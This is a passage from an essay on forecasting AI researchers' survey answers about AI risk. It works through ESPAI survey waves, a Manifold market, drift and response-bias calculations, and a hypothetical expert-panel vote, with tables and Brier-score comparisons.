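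We can learn little about experts from the size of this error. Someone who names one problem has to rank technology above the economy, immigration and everything else, so the percentage can stay tiny while many people grow more worried about AI. In ESPAI, the respondents are researchers who follow AI for their work and answer questions about it directly. The direction of the error might still carry over. The respondents who made this error also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the biology rating that OpenAI would give its models, so they expected too little from the technology in those cases and too strong a public reaction to it.

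### Why do people misjudge opinion?

People may project their own views onto others. The XPT result on proponents of AI risk fits this well, but the NLP survey shows that projection can't explain every error. If everyone who agreed about scaling had chosen the top range and everyone who disagreed had chosen the bottom one, the average guess would have been

0.17 × 90% + 0.83 × 10% = 24%

The actual average was 47%. Most respondents rejected the claim about scaling but thought it had wide support, which is the opposite of projection. In general, projection leads individuals to err in both directions, so averaging their guesses in a survey cancels out much of the error.

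A better explanation for the scaling result may be that researchers hear mostly from colleagues with strong opinions. Large models were getting a lot of attention in 2022, so their enthusiasts may have seemed more typical than they were. Michael and colleagues suggest that social media amplified some views, and 76% of their respondents at least followed the field on Twitter. Respondents also underestimated by more than 15 points how many colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, so they may have heard disproportionately from critics too. This explanation is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the guesses of people who heard from different colleagues, such as those who used Twitter and those who didn't.

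The influence of outspoken colleagues could also explain what looks like projection in the XPT. A person who is very worried about AI probably knows many others who are, and may overestimate the group's concern as a result. The published result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The idea that forecasters overestimate how much news changes opinion has the least support. The question about public concern fits it, but that is a single case. In Ought's contest to predict Shah's revised forecast, predicting no change in his probability of "after 2100 or never" would also have been closer than the winning entry. But that was one person's opinion, and the winner was wrong more about the direction of the change than its size.

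The natural test of how well people predict surveys of AI researchers would be the period between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, when concern about extremely bad outcomes fell despite the release of ChatGPT. Many people would probably have predicted a rise, but only forecasts recorded at the time could show this.

The Manifold market on ESPAI's next median records forecasts of what experts will say. Its price was 69% in March 2026, which meant traders thought a rise was likely. If the median hasn't moved, that will look like another case of forecasters expecting too much change. But some traders may have had the wrong survey question in mind, and we can't tell from the price how many did.

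## How should a forecaster combine these records into a probability?

A forecast of expert opinion can start from the last survey result and then allow for whatever may have changed since. News is best left until late, because it is vivid and easily crowds out duller facts, such as which wave of a survey will count. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Read the resolution rule and identify the exact question and wave.
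2. Estimate the chance that the results will appear in time.
3. Find the last measured value, as the share of respondents on each side of the threshold.
4. Allow for sampling error and drift.
5. Adjust for changes in the sample or the wording.
6. Adjust for news.
7. Compare the answer with other forecasts, such as a market price.

Manifold's market on the next ESPAI is a good test of this procedure. In spring 2026, traders gave a 69% chance that the survey's median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes would rise above 5%. The procedure puts that chance at about 12% without the market price, and at 26% when the price is given some weight.

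AI Impacts has since published the 2024 results, which will settle the market. The calculation uses only what traders could have known before publication, so readers can score it against the published median.

### The wave, the question and the deadline

The market will resolve on the 2024 wave's median for the question about HLMI's overall impact, and a median of exactly 5% means "no". The higher median on the question about losing control of AI is irrelevant.

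In March 2026, the results of this wave were still unpublished, at least 14 months after researchers had answered it. The previous wave's results had taken about three months. Laplace's rule, applied to months, gives a rough starting point. After 15 months without publication, the chance of publication in the next nine is 9/(15 + 9 + 1) = 36%. Grace had told AlexChalk that the results should be out soon, which justifies a higher figure, although that assurance was eight months old by March.

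Suppose a trader thinks there is a 70% chance that results will appear by the end of the year. In a market that resolves "no" if they don't, a 12% chance of a high median would fall to about 8% (0.7 × 12%). This market's creator promised to extend the deadline, so a delay hardly affects the forecast.

### Starting from a share

The median will be above 5% if fewer than half of respondents answer 5% or less. The share who answer 5% or less is a better starting point than the median, because it shows how much opinion would have to change for the median to cross 5%.

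Grace and colleagues don't directly report the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or less, but their figures set an upper limit. In 2022, 48% gave it at least a 10% chance, so at most 52% can have answered 5% or less. In 2023, 38% gave it at least 10%, which raises the limit to 62%. Some respondents will have answered between 5% and 10%, so 60% is a reasonable guess for 2023.

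A careful forecaster would count the researchers' answers from 2023 instead of guessing. The answers are public, as Kauk notes, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code by Adamczewski that anyone can run on them.

The rest of the sum needs three more numbers. Let *s* be the last share, in percent, and *m* the number of points by which the forecaster expects it to fall. Let *d* be the typical size of drift between waves and *e* the sampling error, both as standard deviations. The distance to the threshold, measured in standard deviations, is then

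*z* = (*s* − *m* − 50) / √(*d*² + *e*²)

If changes are normally distributed, a standard normal table converts *z* into a probability. For example, if the share is 52%, with no expected fall, typical drift of 4 points and a sampling error of 1 point, then *z* = 2/√17 = 0.49, and the chance that the share falls below 50% is 31%.

The table repeats the sum for other assumptions, keeping the sampling error at 1 point.

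| Last share answering 5% or less | Expected fall | Drift of 2 points | Drift of 4 points | Drift of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (illustrative, close to 2022) | None | 19% | 31% | 40% |
| 52% | 3 points | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% (close to 2023) | None | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 60% | 3 points | 0.1% | 4% | 19% |

The forecast depends more on the starting share than on anything else in the table. A forecaster who starts from the 2022 result, the only one quoted in the market's description, could reach a probability near the market's 69% by expecting a small rise in concern, but one who starts from the 2023 result would need to expect a very large rise.

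More drift pushes every probability of "yes" towards 50%, which raises the low ones but lowers those in the second row, where the expected share is already below half.

### How much drift to allow

A forecaster can estimate drift from three changes in the earlier surveys. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted safety research prioritized more rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and by another 2 points between 2022 and 2023.

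Part of each change is sampling error, and six years allow more drift than one. If opinion moves at random from year to year, the squares of the changes add up. A forecaster can therefore subtract the squared standard error from each squared change, divide the six-year figure by six, and average the three:

*d*² = [(10² − 2.3²) + (2² − 3.1²) + (19² − 4.8²)/6] / 3 = 48

That makes typical drift about 7 points a year. This estimate is based on only three changes in two questions, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

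The figure of 7 may be too high for beliefs about extinction. The mean answer to ESPAI's broader extinction question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for its question about losing control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Chance could easily explain both changes. Grace and colleagues found that the average probability of extremely good outcomes fell along with that of extremely bad ones, so respondents seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale on that question without becoming much less worried about extinction.

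However, the market resolves on that same question, so a forecaster should give the most weight to the question's own record, in which the one measured yearly change was 10 points. A forecaster who used only the extinction questions, where answers changed less, would be too confident.

### Changes in who answers and what they read

Grace reports that ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical from wave to wave, so a forecaster doesn't need to adjust for wording here. It is less certain that the samples are comparable, because the response rate in 2024 may have been about half that of 2023.

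A lower rate matters only if it changes the balance between worried and unworried respondents. Suppose that 40% of respondents would answer more than 5% if nothing changed, and that the worried group becomes *r* times as likely to take part, relative to the others, as it was in 2023. Its share of the sample becomes

0.4*r* / (0.4*r* + 0.6)

which reaches half when *r* is 1.5. That is as large as the biggest differences in response rate that Christiano found between groups, and here it would have to appear on top of whatever bias 2023 already had. A value of 1.13 would shift the share by 3 points, which seems a more realistic size for an error in either direction.

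There is also some evidence that the response rate makes little difference to this question. According to Grace, the 2016 wave had a somewhat higher rate than the 2023 wave but the same median.

Changes in the mix of respondents probably matter even less. Women made up about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2023 but took part at about 66% of the average rate, so they were 6.6% of the sample. Even if they had taken part at the average rate and every one of them had answered 5% or less, the overall share would have changed by less than 1.5 points.

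Adding 3 points of uncertainty about the sample to drift of 7 and sampling error of 1 gives

*z* = (60 − 50) / √(7² + 1² + 3²) = 1.30

and a 10% chance of a median above 5%. If drift is really 3.5 points, the chance is 2%, and if it is 14 points, the chance is 24%. Someone who considers the three values equally likely should average the three probabilities, which gives 12%.

A much cruder method gives nearly the same number. One of the 14 comparisons between waves for ESPAI's median probabilities was a rise. To avoid reading too much into a few cases, another form of Laplace's rule adds one rise and one non-rise to the record before dividing, which gives (1 + 1)/(14 + 2) = 12.5%. The agreement is partly luck, because those comparisons include medians that were far from changing.

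### What later news can reveal about 2024

News from 2025 and 2026 can't have changed the answers researchers gave in 2024. For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is one person's view two years after the survey.

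Later opinions can still be a clue to earlier ones. Suppose a survey in late 2026 asked the same question of a matching sample and found that only 40% answered 5% or less. If opinion had moved steadily since 2023, it would have been a third of the way there in 2024:

60% − (60% − 40%)/3 = 53%

Given the remaining uncertainty, the chance of a high median in 2024 would rise from 10% to about 30%. But the forecast depends on when opinion moved as well as how far. If researchers had changed their minds because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the later figure would be almost no guide to 2024, and the forecast should stay at 10%.

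In the survey in Sandle's November article, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That result warrants a smaller adjustment than this invented one, because the survey asked about policy and came after the summer's incidents. Moving the 2024 forecast by more than a point or two would be hard to justify on that evidence alone.

### Should the market price change the forecast?

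A forecaster who sees a gap between 12% and 69% should look for a mistake, first in her own estimate. Traders may know something that isn't in the published record. For instance, some may have answered the 2024 survey or talked to people who did.

The market's history suggests less flattering explanations. Some traders may have been thinking of the question about losing control, and others may have started from the 2022 result in the market's description. Trading was also light, at only about 3,300 units of play money, and accounts marked as bots placed several of the "no" bets, for 24 to 50 units each. One of these accounts argued that the 2023 wave should settle the market but put the chance of "yes" at about 55% if the 2024 wave counted instead.

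If someone had seen the results and traded on them, the price would probably have gone close to 0% or 100%. A price of 69% looks more like a general expectation that researchers had grown more worried.

One way to give the price some weight is to ask how likely it is that traders collectively know something the calculation has missed. If that chance is one in four, and the price is right in that case, the combined forecast is

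0.25 × 69% + 0.75 × 12% = 26%

The one in four is a judgment, and a forecaster who trusts small markets more would arrive at a higher probability. Equal weights would give about 40%, still well below the market price.

If the published median is 5% or lower, a forecast of 26% gets a Brier score of 0.07 and the market price gets 0.48. If the median is higher, the forecast gets 0.55 and the market price gets 0.10. A single result can't show which method is better, though a median above 5% would be a reason to doubt either the starting share or the estimate of drift.

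Asking a language model how dangerous AI is would be a poor substitute for these records when predicting researchers' answers. The models that Kauk questioned gave a median answer of 10% to ESPAI's broader extinction question, compared with 5% among researchers. The models also agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers answered between 0% and 70%.

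The share of yes-or-no questions that resolve "yes" on a forecasting site is a weak starting point because it depends on how people phrase their questions. The market's creator could have asked whether the median would stay at or below 5%, which would swap "yes" and "no" without changing anything about researchers. The share also depends on the subject. All three of AI Digest's resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings came out "yes", while the State of AI Report's predictions came true about half the time. A site's overall rate may help someone who knows nothing about a question, but it adds almost nothing once earlier waves of the same survey are available.

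### A panel vote on a safety milestone

Some expert-opinion questions have no earlier survey wave to start from. For example, a question might ask whether most of a panel of 51 alignment researchers will agree, at the end of 2028, that a monitoring tool reliably detects deception in the most advanced models. The forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that such a tool will exist by then and how well the panel will recognize it.

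Suppose she gives the milestone a 20% chance. She thinks that a majority would agree with probability 70% if it had been reached, and with probability 5% if it hadn't. The chance of a "yes" vote is then

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% + 4% = 18%

The answer is close to her 20% for the milestone only because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. More than a fifth of the "yes" votes she expects would be mistaken.

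| Chance of the milestone | Majority agrees if it is reached | Majority agrees if it isn't | Chance of a "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 70% | 15% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| 40% | 70% | 5% | 31% |

When a milestone is unlikely to have been reached, the rate of mistaken agreement deserves the most attention. A 10-point change in that rate moves the forecast by 8 points, because it applies to the 80% of cases in which the milestone hasn't been reached, while the same change in the rate of correct agreement moves the forecast by only 2.

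The robustness leaderboard suggests that experts may agree mistakenly when they vote too early. Several defenses looked strong when their inventors announced them, then failed against better attacks. A panel that votes a month after an announcement is more likely to be wrong than one that votes after two years of attempts to break the defense, so the date of the vote can matter as much as the panel's expertise.

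These rates are for the majority, and they can be very different from the rates for individual members. If each of the 51 researchers independently had a 60% chance of recognizing a real success, a majority would recognize it about 93% of the time. If each independently had a 20% chance of being fooled, a majority would almost never be fooled. But panelists read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so their errors aren't independent. The 5% in the calculation is mostly the chance that something misleads the whole group.

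An average forecast of the panel's vote can't replace these estimates. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid progress". Someone with that expectation might be sure that the share will be close to 23%, which leaves no chance of a majority. Or she might see a 46% chance of a bare majority and a 54% chance that nobody chooses it, which also averages 23%. An expected share of 23% is therefore compatible with any chance of a majority from 0% to 46%.

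She also has to allow for the vote not happening. If the panel has a 10% chance of closing before the vote, and the question would then resolve as "no", her 18% becomes 16%. If the question would be cancelled instead, 18% remains the right forecast, because the forecast will be scored only if the vote takes place.

### Can survey results drift in a predictable direction?

A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect her probability to rise on average. If she puts a risk at 10% today but expects her estimate next year to average 13%, she already has reasons to say 13% and should say it now.

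People often stretch this into a claim that every change of opinion is unpredictable, which doesn't follow. The rule concerns the average of one person's possible future beliefs, and the most likely change can still have a known direction. Suppose every researcher puts the risk at 6%, and a test next year has a 10% chance of revealing a serious danger. If it does, they will all say 51%, and if it doesn't, they will all say 1%. Their beliefs are consistent, because

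0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 1% = 6%

Yet the survey median has a 90% chance of falling. Opinion about a rare danger might move a little like this, falling slowly in quiet years and rising sharply after an alarming one. A forecaster who knows only that researchers are well calibrated can't rule out a predictable fall in the median.

Real respondents can also be slow to take in evidence. Suppose 60% of researchers answer 5% or less, 45% would do so if everyone had thought through what is already known, and researchers close a fifth of that gap each year. The expected fall over the next year is 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Turnover can have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. If newcomers replace a fifth of the field each year, and 45% of newcomers answer 5% or less compared with 60% of those who leave, the share also falls by 3 points.

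It is hard to know in advance which way experts' answers will shift, and by how much. ESPAI's respondents seem to have been slow to notice progress in 2022, and their dates for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier. Someone who had spotted the lag could have predicted the direction of that shift. But the same reasoning would have led many people to expect more concern about extremely bad outcomes, and the share expressing it fell.

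In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, but the small group that had answered both surveys moved its combined date for HLMI later. Researchers' greater optimism about particular tasks would have been a poor guide to the direction of their HLMI forecasts.

An expected shift of 3 points towards concern is therefore plausible for ESPAI, but so is no shift or a shift in the other direction. If a forecaster starts from 60% and assumes drift of 7 points and the same allowance for the sample, including the full 3-point shift would raise the chance of a high median from 10% to 18%. A forecaster who gave the slow-updating story a 50% chance, and otherwise expected no shift, would put the chance of a high median at about 14%.

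### When to leave the base rate

Relying heavily on past waves has worked well for ESPAI's questions about the consequences of AI. Most of the medians that can be compared between waves didn't change, despite everything that happened in the field between 2016 and 2023. Repeating the last published answer would have been more accurate than most predictions of how the news would change researchers' opinions.

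The case against it is that AI is now changing much faster than when researchers answered those surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. It also notes that Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI have shrunk from around 50 years to about five. In spring 2026, METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete doubled while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting forecasts of it.

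These examples are about dates and abilities, which have always moved more than the median probability of an extremely bad outcome. They are a strong reason not to reuse an old date for HLMI, but a weaker reason to expect the risk median to change. Fast progress also doesn't show which way opinions on risk will move, since researchers might see new dangers in more capable systems or feel reassured after using them every day. Without evidence for one direction, a forecaster should respond to rapid change by assuming more drift, which moves the forecast closer to 50% but not past it.

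A larger departure needs specific evidence, not just a sense that times have changed. A recent measurement of the same question would be enough, as would a new sample known to hold different views. A mechanism such as slow updating can justify a shift if the forecaster can roughly estimate its size and point to a previous case in the same survey. An alarming incident is an intermediate case. It should change some people's estimates, but the adversarial collaboration on AI risk found that even the best cruxes were expected to close only about 5% of the gap between its two groups.

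The forecast should also account for the time since the last survey. Suppose AI Impacts ran another wave at the end of 2026, and a forecaster had only the 2023 results. Drift of 7 points a year would come to 7 × √3 = 12 points over three years, since random changes partly cancel out. With no expected shift, the chance of a median above 5% would be 21%. If the forecaster expected the events of 2026 to have moved 6% of respondents from 5% or below to above 5%, the chance would be 37%. Doubling the drift as well would raise it to 44%.

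By that point the 2023 survey has little influence on the answer, and a forecaster would do much better to start again from the 2024 results.
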